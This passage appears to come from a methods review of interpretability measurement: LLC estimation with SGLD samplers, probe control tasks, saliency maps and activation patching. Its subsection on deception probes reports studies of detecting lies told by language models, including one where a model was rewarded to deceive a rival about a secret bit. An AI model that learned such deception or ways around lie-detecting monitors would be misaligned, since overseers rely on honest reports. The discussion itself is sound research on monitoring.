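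The variants with individual step sizes were clearly better at 1 million and 10 million parameters. Their lead was narrower at 100 million, and the results were less clear at 100,000. On the small networks with generic optima, the momentum samplers did best overall. The LLC estimates from RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD varied little on these networks but were consistently too high, for reasons Hitchcock and Hoogland could not explain. Plain SGLD was accurate at generic optima but underestimated the LLC at special ones. The best sampler and step size therefore depend partly on how degenerate the network is, which is usually what the analyst is trying to find out.

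The samplers also differed in how they failed. When the step size was too large, RMSPropSGLD gave values far above the theoretical maximum of d/2, and its loss showed large spikes. Hitchcock and Hoogland count this as an advantage, because an analyst who doesn't know the true value can still see that something is wrong. AdamSGLD got worse gradually, with no obvious sign of a problem in its loss.

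They then estimated the LLC of one attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) in a four-layer transformer language model throughout training. Nobody knows the true value here, so they could only compare how stable the estimates were. Over step sizes from 0.0001 to 0.003, RMSPropSGLD gave consistent curves and plain SGLD did not. When the step size was too large, RMSPropSGLD returned an error value, whereas plain SGLD could return plausible but wrong numbers without warning, so a reasonable-looking SGLD estimate is not enough to show that the sampler worked. The published comparison covers only one head in one small model, and stable estimates can still be inaccurate, as the overestimates at generic optima show.

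Another way to test a sampler is to compare it with a more exact one. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (Furman and Lau, 2024) compares SGLD with a method that uses the full dataset at every step and corrects for the error of finite steps. On a small nonlinear network, their estimates agreed at every dataset size from 100 to 100,000, which is good evidence that small batches do little harm on that network. But both methods used the same step size, so if it was too small for the chains to reach the flat directions, both estimates would have been too low by similar amounts.

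### Calibration without a known value

For most networks, analysts have to judge the settings from the sampler's behaviour. One method is to sweep the step size and look for a plateau, a range in which the estimate hardly changes. In the table above, the plateau at step 500 runs from about 0.01 to 0.1. At smaller step sizes the chain hasn't settled, and at larger ones the steps are too coarse. A plateau shows that the step size suits the chosen γ and nβ, but not that γ and nβ are suitable themselves. With γ = a, the plateau would be just as flat, with an estimate near 1/4.

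An analyst could also sweep γ, but the estimate may not plateau. By the formula for exact sampling, a direction loses more than half its contribution once γ exceeds nβh. If a network's curvatures are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, every tenfold increase in γ suppresses about the same number of directions, so the estimate falls steadily. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) treats the localisation radius as a "scale index", which helps to define the quantity measured, and the chain length as a "consistency control", which only affects accuracy. It calibrates the finite steps on two small losses, u² and u²v², both with an LLC of 1/2.

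The loss trace, a plot of the loss at each step of the chain, shows whether burn-in was long enough. Lau and colleagues recommend running the chain until the trace is flat, and warn that even a slow upward slope can mean a serious underestimate. In their tests on deep linear networks, they discarded the first 90% of each chain. They also recommend computing how often an exact sampler would have accepted the chain's steps, and aiming for 90% to 95%. Their text says to increase the step size if the rate is lower. This must be a slip, because they explain that a low rate means the steps are too large.

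A trace can also show that the chain has left the region it was supposed to measure. If the chain finds parameters with a lower loss than w*, the estimate can become negative. This can happen in the toy model of superposition, a small network that has to represent more features than it has dimensions. It trains in distinct phases, with the loss falling in steps while the LLC rises, and a chain that starts in an early phase can drop into a later one with a lower loss. Suppose that nβ is 100 and the loss at w* is 0.10. If the chain spends half its time around 0.13 and then drops to 0.09, the two halves give estimates of 3 and −1. Their average is 1, which looks reasonable but describes neither phase. The drop would be obvious in the trace. Lau and colleagues suggest smaller steps, a shorter chain or a larger γ, but note that each has a drawback, because the chain may explore too little or localisation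 may mask the shape of the loss.

### Inverse temperature as resolution

The LLC is defined in the limit of zero tolerance, but a sampler always works at a finite tolerance of roughly 1/(nβ). For example, the loss w⁴ + 0.01w² has a true LLC of 1/2, because the quadratic term dominates very close to zero. Further out, the loss behaves like w⁴, whose LLC is 1/4. With exact sampling and no localisation, the estimate is 0.27 at nβ = 100, 0.37 at 10,000 and 0.49 at 1,000,000. Each estimate correctly describes the loss at its own scale, so the gaps from 1/2 are not sampling errors.

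Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, make a similar argument about language models. They decompose the distribution of text into modes, patterns ranked by strength, such as pairs of tokens that often occur together. They then compare two chains with the same random noise, one using the real distribution and one using a version without the weak modes. If the model's predictions and gradients hardly respond to the weak modes, the two LLC estimates are provably close. The bound on their difference grows with nβ, so at a higher inverse temperature the estimate can reflect rarer patterns. On this view, the inverse temperature sets the resolution of the estimate, so estimates at different temperatures measure different quantities.

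This would help to explain why LLC estimates are fairly stable in practice, even though the theory assumes that w* is a minimum of the loss and large language models are rarely trained to one. Chen and Murfet suggest that w* may be close to a minimum for the patterns the model has already learned, but they do not claim to have settled the question.

Their theorem requires the steepest curvature, multiplied by nβ, to be less than γ, which is a restrictive condition. In recent experiments on the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, they used nβ = 10 and γ = 300, so the steepest curvature must be below 30. They found no published figures for large transformers, but cite a maximum of 150 for a much smaller image network. In the one-parameter example, the condition becomes nβh < γ, which holds exactly when localisation removes more than half of the true value. The proof therefore covers only estimates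 that localisation has changed a great deal, at least where the loss is roughly quadratic.

The Pythia settings are also far from those of the accuracy tests. Hitchcock and Hoogland used a million examples, β = 1/log n and γ = 1, so nβ was about 72,000. At those settings, localisation halves the contribution of a direction with a curvature of 0.000014. At the Pythia settings, it halves the contribution of a direction with a curvature of 30, which is about two million times larger. The networks have different curvatures, so this ratio alone doesn't show how much of the LLC is missing on Pythia. But accuracy in those tests isn't evidence of accuracy at such different settings.

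A theorem by Watanabe guarantees that the estimator becomes unbiased as n grows, if β shrinks in proportion to 1/log n. The older view that β only affects accuracy is correct in this limit, but a finite dataset never reaches it. It therefore seems better to report nβ and γ as part of the quantity's name, much as Li and Ni separate two-shot from zero-shot accuracy.

### Findings that depend only on order

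Many studies of training need only the direction in which the LLC changes, not its true value. Their findings would still hold if every estimate were off by the same factor, but the factor is not always the same. Suppose that model A has two directions with a curvature of 100, and model B has three with a curvature of 1. Their true LLCs are 1 and 1.5. With exact sampling and nβ = 10, the estimates depend on γ as follows.

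| γ | Model A | Model B | Higher estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.50 | B |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.36 | B |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.75 | A |
| 300 | 0.77 | 0.05 | A |

The reversal can occur even when γ is the same for both models. When γ is large, each direction contributes approximately nβh/(2γ), so the estimate is proportional to the sum of the curvatures instead of the number of directions. A chain that is too short has the same effect because it has spread equally far in every direction, so the loss has risen most in the directions with the highest curvature.

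Hitchcock and Hoogland measured how often the estimates put two networks in the right order. On the larger networks, RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD ordered pairs correctly over a wider range of step sizes than the other samplers, including some step sizes too small to give accurate values. This supports the common practice of relying on comparisons between estimates. However, networks within a size class differed greatly. Those in the 10-million class had between 2 and 20 layers and widths from 500 to 2,000, so many pairs must have been easy to order. Successive checkpoints saved during one model's training may differ much less, but they share an architecture, so more of their error may cancel.

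Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, studied grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later succeeds on new ones. They trained small networks with a quadratic activation to add numbers modulo a prime p. Averaged over 100 seeds, the estimated local learning coefficient (LLC) rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on new examples improved, which they interpret as a move from a complex solution to a simpler one.

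They also derived a formula for the final LLC, K(3p − 1)/2 for a network with K hidden units, and confirmed that the estimates grow linearly with both p and K. This is a weak test of the estimator, because the estimates would still grow linearly if each were half the true value. The formula is also almost equal to half the network's parameter count, 3pK, and any measure proportional to that count would show the same linear trends.

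The peak is more informative, but it has two possible explanations. The sum of the curvatures, which Cullen and colleagues estimated separately, rose and fell almost together with the estimated LLC until the end of grokking. A real drop in the LLC could produce this pattern, but so could localisation or a short chain, if either made the estimator measure curvature instead. After grokking, the estimated LLC kept falling while the curvature rose, so by then the estimate was not just a measure of curvature. Repeating the run with a smaller γ and a longer chain would show whether the peak stays where it is.

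Lau and colleagues also reported that in ResNet18, an image classifier, higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all led to lower LLC estimates and higher test accuracy. They kept the sampler's settings fixed within each set of experiments, used five seeds, and removed the few runs that diverged or gave negative values. The learning-rate experiments used a step size of 2 × 10⁻⁷ and 3,000 steps. With 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, nβ is about 4,600. By the arithmetic of the one-parameter example, a direction then reaches half its full contribution by the end of the chain only if its curvature is above about 0.25. If higher learning rates lead to flatter solutions, some of the drop in the estimates could come from directions that the chain had no time to explore. The consistent pattern across three training choices makes the finding credible, but those choices could all affect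 curvature in the same way.

Comparisons are harder still when the settings change between experiments. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) lists step sizes from 0.00001 to 0.003 across its five experiments, each tuned separately for numerical stability. Separate tuning is reasonable for following one network over time, but differences between the experiments' estimates may come from the settings. Some newer work, such as *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), uses the more robust sampler, SGLD with individual step sizes. This reduces the risk from a badly chosen step size but does not remove the effects of γ and nβ. Chen and Murfet note that research on transformers has hardly examined how estimates change with β, beyond choosing a value that works.

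## Control experiments: probe capacity and what a probe score shows

To train a probe, a researcher freezes the network, runs it on labelled examples and saves the activations at a chosen layer. In part-of-speech tagging, each example is a word in a sentence and its label is a tag such as "plural noun". A linear probe turns the activation vector h into one score per tag, Wh + b, and training adjusts only W and b. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) probe adds one or more hidden layers between h and the scores, so it can fit more complex relations between activations and tags. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on new sentences.

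A probe can learn a task by itself, as in part-of-speech tagging. Most English words nearly always take the same tag, so a probe can do well by identifying the word from the activations and memorising its usual tag. The probe then gets only the word's identity from the network, and the grammatical information is in the probe's own weights. More capacity makes this memorisation easier, and the alignment theorem covers the extreme case, where nothing limits the map.

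### Random labels for every word

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorise. They used ELMo, an early language model, and built the control task for part-of-speech tagging in three steps:

1. For each distinct word, draw one of the 45 tags at random, with common tags drawn more often.
2. Give that tag to every occurrence of the word, whatever the sentence.
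3. Train the same kind of probe on these labels and test it on new sentences.

Grammar does not help predict the labels in the control task, so the probe can succeed only by recognising words and memorising their labels. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

Their other task was to find each word's grammatical parent in the sentence. For its control, each distinct word gets one of three rules at random: point to itself, to the first word or to the last word. Because this task relates two words, the simplest probe is bilinear, which means it combines the two words' activation vectors using a single weight matrix.

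| Task and probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech, MLP with one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech, MLP with two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Parent word, bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Parent word, MLP with one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Parent word, MLP with two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

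On part-of-speech tagging, adding a hidden layer raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and by 21.6 on the random ones. The small gain on the real task is therefore poor evidence that ELMo encodes parts of speech in a non-linear form. (The paper's text gives the bilinear probe a selectivity of 16.7, but its table of results shows that this figure belongs to a version with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training.)

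Researchers often used dropout to keep probes simple, but it did not reliably make the MLPs more selective. On part-of-speech tagging, it lowered the larger MLP's selectivity from 4.2 to 3.4. Shrinking the hidden layer worked much better. When the smaller MLP's hidden layer was cut from 1,000 units to 10, its selectivity rose to 16.6 and its accuracy on the real tags was still 97.2%.

Hewitt and Liang concluded from the parent-word task that a bilinear probe cannot extract some information about sentence structure. The evidence for this was weaker after they chose settings that favoured selectivity. The smaller MLP then scored 90.5%, slightly below the bilinear probe's 91.0%. The larger MLP still scored 1.8 points higher than the bilinear probe, but its selectivity was only 3.0.

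### Two layers of ELMo

ELMo has two layers that take account of a word's context. Several studies had found that probes on the first layer tag parts of speech more accurately, which suggests that the first layer represents them better. Hewitt and Liang compared both layers with an untrained network that received ELMo's ordinary word vectors. These are the results for linear probes:

| Activations | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
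|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| First layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

Accuracy is 0.6 points higher on the first layer, but selectivity is 5.4 points higher on the second. As an alternative hypothesis, Hewitt and Liang suggest that a probe can identify words more easily from the first layer, which is closer to the input, and use them to guess tags. Selectivity cannot confirm this, because the subtraction does not show how much of the accuracy on real tags came from memorised words. They also call the second layer's greater selectivity consistent across tasks, but the bilinear probe for parent words was slightly more selective on the first layer (6.7 versus 6.2).

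### Untrained networks as a baseline

Another control keeps the labels but replaces the trained network with an untrained one. In 2018, Zhang and Bowman found that probes tagged parts of speech almost as accurately from an untrained network as from a trained one. When they gave the probes fewer training examples, probes on the trained network were clearly more accurate, probably because memorising words takes more data than learning a general rule.

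In the table above, ELMo's second layer beats the untrained network by only 0.3 points in accuracy but by 10.8 points in selectivity. The selectivity gap suggests that the probe on ELMo's second layer relied much less on memorised words than the probe on the untrained network. An analyst who looked only at accuracy could conclude that ELMo's second layer had learned almost nothing about parts of speech.

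The result also depends on how much of the network is untrained. Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word vectors. *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) reset every parameter of GPT-2, and an MLP probe's accuracy fell from 94.0% to 47.9%. The two studies used different models and data, so the comparison is rough, but a baseline that keeps trained word vectors is probably much harder to beat.

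### When the two controls disagree

Li and colleagues also tested a method without a separate probe. They placed a series of trained vectors, called a prefix, before the sentence to make the frozen GPT-2 itself output the tag. They compared this method with an MLP and a linear probe.

| Method | Real tags, trained GPT-2 | Random tags, trained GPT-2 | Selectivity | Real tags, untrained GPT-2 | Random tags, untrained GPT-2 |
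|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix | 94.3 | 74.5 | 19.8 | 13.1 | 7.7 |
| MLP | 94.0 | 69.6 | 24.4 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Linear | 89.6 | 48.8 | 40.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |

The prefix ranks worst of the three methods on selectivity but best on the untrained baseline, because on an untrained network it barely beats always guessing the most common tag, which scores 12.6%. Li and colleagues attribute the contradiction to an assumption behind control tasks, that success on random labels comes from the probe alone. Under that assumption, resetting GPT-2 should not affect accuracy on the random tags, but resetting it lowered that accuracy by 13 to 67 points.

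This is a good objection to using selectivity as a measure of a probe's capacity. It weakens the comparison of ELMo's layers less, because Hewitt and Liang already assume in their explanation that words are easier to identify in some activations than in others. The untrained baseline also doesn't prove that the prefix extracts only what GPT-2 already encodes, because the prefix works through the network's own layers, and Li and colleagues suggest that random layers may stop the prefix from learning.

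### Description length

Pimentel and colleagues had asked for a rigorous definition of how easily a probe can extract information. Voita and Titov proposed one in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), which counts the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. In the version called online coding, the sender transmits the first t₁ labels without a probe, at log₂ K bits each for K possible labels. Both sides then train the same probe on these labels, use it to encode the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. The total is

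L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(block i + 1 | its activations),

where pᵢ is the probability that a probe trained on the first i blocks gives to the correct labels in the next one. A representation gets a short code if probes learn the task from it accurately and with few examples.

Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no labels, in blocks of 100, 200 and 700. The first block takes 100 bits to encode with either representation. With representation A, the probe needs 0.2 bits per label in the second block and 0.1 in the third, for a total of 100 + 40 + 70 = 210 bits. With representation B, it needs 0.8 and then 0.1, for a total of 100 + 160 + 70 = 330 bits. The two probes would score equally well on a test at the end, but the code lengths show that the task was easier to learn from A.

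Voita and Titov reported that probe accuracy barely distinguished trained networks from random ones, or real tags from random tags, unless they restricted the probe or its training data. Description length distinguished them without such restrictions, though it still depends on the probe family and the block sizes.

Researchers can also report results for probes of many capacities. In *Does My Representation Capture X?*, Ferreira, Rozanova and colleagues (2021) presented software that trains probes of varying complexity and plots accuracy and selectivity for each. They advise trusting a comparison between representations more if it holds across the whole range of complexity, and being suspicious when accuracy rises while selectivity falls.

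### The board in an Othello model

Limiting a probe's capacity can also hide information the network represents. *Emergent World Representations* (2022), by Kenneth Li and colleagues, trained a small GPT model to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves, without ever showing it a board. The researchers then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified about 20% of squares, while an MLP probe misclassified 1.7%. On an untrained copy of the model, the MLP probe's error was 26.2%, so the probe was not working out the board by itself. The researchers concluded that the model tracked the board in a non-linear form.

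In 2023, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg relabelled each piece by whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, and linear probes then got about 99% of squares right. To see why the new labels matter, let m be +1 for a piece belonging to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's piece, and let s be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. The piece is black when m × s is +1 and white when it is −1. No weighted sum of m and s has the same sign as their product in all four cases, so a linear probe cannot compute a piece's colour from m and s, even if both are linearly encoded, whereas an MLP can compute the product.

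The conclusion that the model tracks the board still held, but the conclusion about how it represents the board was reversed. The linear probes had failed because of how the researchers described the board. A low linear probe score is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks a linear representation of a closely related property.

### Probes for deception

Safety researchers train probes to detect lies and to find out whether a model's activations still contain the truth when the model gives a false answer. They usually report AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen lie above a randomly chosen honest answer. Chance is 0.5, and a value near 0 means the probe ranks almost every pair backwards.

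In these studies, the layer and the training data have often mattered more than probe capacity. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained probes on 1,000 examples from one collection of lies and honest answers, then tested them on four other kinds of lie told by Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. The quadratic probe in the table also uses products of pairs of activations.

| Kind of lie | Linear, 20% depth | Linear, 66% depth | Quadratic, 20% depth | Quadratic, 66% depth |
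|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about itself | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Wrong answers to hazardous questions | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.12 |

The quadratic probe did better in only three of the eight comparisons. Moving the linear probe to the deeper layer raised its score from below chance to above chance for the gender secret, and lowered it from above chance to below chance for the hazardous questions. Moustafa and colleagues trained no control probes, ran no significance tests, and tried only two depths, so small differences in the table may be noise. The drop from 0.64 to 0.31 is harder to dismiss as noise, because most of their other probes show a similar drop. *Telling FIBS* (2026), another recent study of deception probes, uses the same six layers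 for its linear and MLP probes, which makes the effect of capacity easier to isolate.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) trained linear probes on layer 20 and tuned the penalty on large weights. When trained and tested on the same dataset, the probes scored at least 0.993 on nine of ten datasets, so a lack of capacity cannot explain most failures on new kinds of lie.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how a probe's training data can reverse a conclusion. Jayabahu rewarded the model Gemma-2-9B for telling a secret bit (0 or 1) to an ally and the opposite bit to a rival. A linear probe trained on conversations with allies to read the true bit scored 0.006 at the final layer when tested on conversations with rivals. With allies, the true bit and the rewarded answer are always the same, so the probe could have learned either. Probes trained on both kinds of conversation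 scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the low score was not evidence that the model had hidden or lost the truth.

The second set of probes had about twice as many examples. The prompt also stated the secret bit, so these probes may have decoded a retained copy of the prompt. The result shows that the truth could still be decoded from the activations, but it doesn't show that the model believed or used it. Layer choice mattered here too, since the probes trained only on allies also reached 1.000 at some earlier layers.

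Random labels would probably not have exposed this problem. A probe can be highly selective and still have learned a property other than the target that matches the labels in training. To find out which property it learned, researchers need test cases in which the two disagree. The interpretability survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the target property.

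In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) reported that probes identified with 100% accuracy whether Qwen3-14B was doing deductive, inductive or abductive reasoning. Accuracy fell to chance after they removed information about the source of each question, the number of options and the length of the response. They concluded that the probes had detected format. But each type of reasoning came from a single benchmark, so the source alone determines the label, and removing it would also remove any real signal about reasoning. The control undermines the claim that the probes detected the type of reasoning, but it doesn't show that the model treats the three types alike.

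Regularisation, which penalises large weights, can change what a probe appears to rely on while barely changing its score. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied probes for truth using a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a few active features out of many. They trained a linear probe with no penalty and with three penalty strengths, and its training accuracy stayed between 98% and 100%. They also compared the 30 features with the largest weights in each case, and as the penalty increased, the overlap with the unpenalised probe fell from about 23 features to 18 and then to 4. Because the list of top features depended so heavily on the penalty, they switched to a probe with no penalty to choose.

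### A claim that survived its controls

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) gave their probes a more demanding test in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. They had Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B solve problems from 25 tasks step by step, and saved the activations at each token. They then copied each saved activation into a run in which the model had to answer immediately. They labelled the activation "recovering" if the model answered correctly and "failed" if it didn't. Linear probes predicted these labels with an average AUROC of 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen.

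Activations from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. Mehrafarin and Konstas built two controls to test for this. In the first, all activations at a given position in a task shared a random label, which a probe could learn only by detecting position. In the second, they shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position, so each position kept its success rate but the labels no longer matched the activations. Probes averaged 0.62 for Llama and 0.60 for Qwen on the first control, and 0.55 and 0.53 on the second, all well below the probes trained on the original labels.

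Mehrafarin and Konstas also chose the penalty by cross-validation, without using the test questions, and never tested a probe on a question from its training data. Across the three late layers they examined, average AUROC varied by at most 0.019. With shuffled labels as the control, selectivity was positive for all 50 combinations of task and model. The weakest combination was causal judgement with Qwen, where the probe scored only 0.52 and did slightly worse than the control based on random labels for each position.

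These controls make position an unlikely explanation for the result as a whole, but they do not rule out question difficulty. Some questions have many more recovering activations than others, and the shuffling removes this difference along with any other link between labels and questions. A probe that only detected easy questions would therefore also beat the control. Scoring the probes separately within each question would show whether they can tell recovering activations from failed ones when difficulty is the same.

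## One choice varied at a time: saliency maps, patching and circuit faithfulness

Researchers can test a setting by changing only it and checking whether the result changes, even when they have no known answer to compare with.

### Saliency maps

A saliency map, or attribution map, is a heatmap of the parts of an image that count for or against a classifier's decision. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen, in *SAM* (2020), made the first systematic study of how these maps depend on their settings. They used 1,735 photographs and four classifiers: GoogLeNet, ResNet-50, and a "robust" version of each, trained to ignore small adversarial changes to the pixels. For each image they made a map with a reference setting, changed the setting and compared the two maps. The table gives their average structural similarity, which is 1 for identical maps. It covers four methods:

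- **SmoothGrad** averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the image.
- **Sliding Patch** covers one square at a time and records how far the classifier's confidence drops.
- **LIME** greys out random sets of regions and estimates each region's effect.
- **Meaningful Perturbation** searches for the smallest blurred area that removes the classifier's confidence, here from a random starting point.

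| Method and setting changed | GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 | Robust GoogLeNet | Robust ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad, 50 to 800 copies | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Sliding Patch, width 52 to 54 pixels | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Sliding Patch, width 5 to 53 pixels | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| LIME, random seed | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Meaningful Perturbation, random seed | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

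LIME's maps changed a great deal when only the seed changed, but averaging over seeds would reduce this variation. The width of the patch used to hide part of the image, like the baseline in integrated gradients, helps to define what is being measured. When a tennis ball was 84 pixels wide, patches up to 29 pixels wide gave a blank map, because hiding so little of the ball barely affected the classifier. When the ball was 19 pixels wide, large patches gave a map that marked an area bigger than the ball.

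Smoothing also affected comparisons between networks. Using more noisy copies raised the average similarity between the ordinary ResNet's SmoothGrad maps and the robust ResNet's plain gradient maps by a factor of up to 1.4. A reader could conclude that the two networks rely on the same pixels, although their unsmoothed maps look quite different.

Bansal and colleagues then scored the maps for correctness, for example by how well they located the main object. With LIME on the ordinary ResNet, the average location error was 0.30, and the error for a single image varied across seeds with a standard deviation of 0.16. Averaging over the whole dataset hid this variation. If it is independent from image to image, the average over 1,735 images has a standard deviation of about 0.16/√1735, or 0.004. Someone who compares methods by their average score can therefore ignore the seed, but it matters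 to a doctor who wants an explanation of one diagnosis. The location score is also an imperfect measure of correctness, because a classifier may be using the background.

### Activation patching and circuits

Activation patching applies a similar test to the inside of a network. A common test case is indirect object identification, the name-completion task from the alignment-map experiments. One version has three steps:

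1. Run the model on a clean prompt, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and save its activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, in which "Mary" replaces the second "John", so that the right answer is now "John".
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace one component's activation with the saved one, and measure how far the output moves back towards "Mary".

Researchers repeat the last step for every component. They often measure the output by the logit difference, which is the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John".

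In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used a more targeted form of patching to find a circuit for this task in GPT-2 small, made up of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some heads detect that a name has occurred twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and "name movers" copy the remaining name to the output. Two "negative name movers" make the right answer less likely.

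To test the circuit, they ablated every head outside it, replacing each head's activation with its average over sentences with three unrelated names. This removes information about who is who but keeps the grammar. The average logit difference was 3.56 for the full model and 3.10 for the circuit, a faithfulness score of 87%.

A single score like this can miss components. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because "backup" heads took over. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses the task, partly because new findings can be compared with the known circuit. It reports an accuracy of about 80% for GPT-2 small, whereas Wang and colleagues found that the model preferred the right name to the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The figures probably differ because the model can prefer "Mary" to "John" and still rank some other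 word first.

### How to corrupt the prompt and measure the output

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared corrupting the prompt by replacing a key word with a similar word, as in the steps above, with adding strong random noise to the word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it. They also compared three output measures: the logit difference, the probability of the right answer, and the KL divergence, which compares all the model's predictions with those on the clean prompt. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average head's. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero.

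| Corruption of the second "John" | Output measure | Heads found to help | Heads found to hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Logit difference | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Replacement | Probability | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7 |
| Replacement | KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise | Logit difference | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
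| Noise | Probability | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise | KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |

Four heads (5.5, 7.9, 8.6 and 10.7) appear in every row, so the evidence for them does not depend on these choices. Head 0.10 appears only under noise, and with the wrong sign, since Wang and colleagues had found that it helps by detecting the repeated name. Zhang and Nanda suspect that the noise breaks this head, which is in the first layer and reads the noisy embedding directly. Noise also disrupted the name movers. They gave 0.58 of their attention to the right name on clean prompts, but under noise they gave the two names nearly equal attention, 0.26 and 0.21. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, but it is still a good reason to prefer replacement.

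The probability metric did not detect head 11.10 because the model gave "Mary" an average probability of only 0.03 after replacement, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. Detecting a harmful head required a drop of 0.027, nearly all of that probability. The logit difference has no such floor, which is why Zhang and Nanda recommend it.

The choice of word to corrupt mattered even more. All six methods in the table missed at least two of the three name movers (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0). When Zhang and Nanda instead corrupted "Mary" and the first "John", five of the six found all three. But none of the six then detected the heads that steer attention away from the repeated name, so neither corruption revealed the whole circuit.

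They also re-examined a prominent claim about factual recall, the ability to complete prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". Meng et al. (2022) had reported that recall is concentrated in the early-middle MLP layers, which process each token separately, and at the last token of the subject ("Tower"). GPT-2 XL showed a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but with replacement the peak was two to five times lower and hardly stood out. The evidence for the last subject token depended on the output measure. Under noise, its total effect was 1.74 times that of the middle subject tokens when measured by probability, but only 0.77 times when measured by logit difference, which would make the middle tokens more important.

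In arithmetic problems on another model, GPT-J, replacement gave sharper peaks than noise for addition and subtraction, and the two methods nearly agreed for multiplication. An analyst therefore can't correct for the choice of corruption by assuming that the same method always overstates.

### Six choices in a circuit test

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, listed six choices that together define an ablation:

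| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Granularity | Heads and MLP layers, heads with their inputs separated, neurons, or sparse features |
| Component type | A node (a component's whole output), an edge (what one component passes to another), or a branch (a full path from input to output) |
| Replacement value | Zero, an average, the activation from another prompt (resampling), or noise |
| Token positions | All positions, or only specified ones |
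| Direction | Damage a clean run, or repair a corrupted one |
| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it |

They classified seven published studies and found that no two had made the same six choices. A faithfulness score of 87% in one study is therefore not directly comparable with the same score in another.

Miller and colleagues then retested the name-completion circuit, which Wang and colleagues had described as a set of edges but tested by ablating nodes. Ablating edges instead raised the score substantially. With edges and specified token positions, which best match the original hypothesis, the median score was well above 100%, so the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. Ablating at all token positions consistently lowered the score. Resampling gave lower scores than averaging, although the difference was statistically significant only for nodes.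 Some combinations gave scores below 0%, which means that the circuit favoured the wrong name.

Even the order of averaging and dividing changed the score. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Computing a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives (75% + 200%)/2, or 138%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and the other order gave substantially higher scores. Averaging last also gives great weight to prompts where the full model's logit difference between the two names is close to zero, and some of these had scores in the tens of thousands of percent. The circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts, much as saliency maps were stable on average but not for single images.

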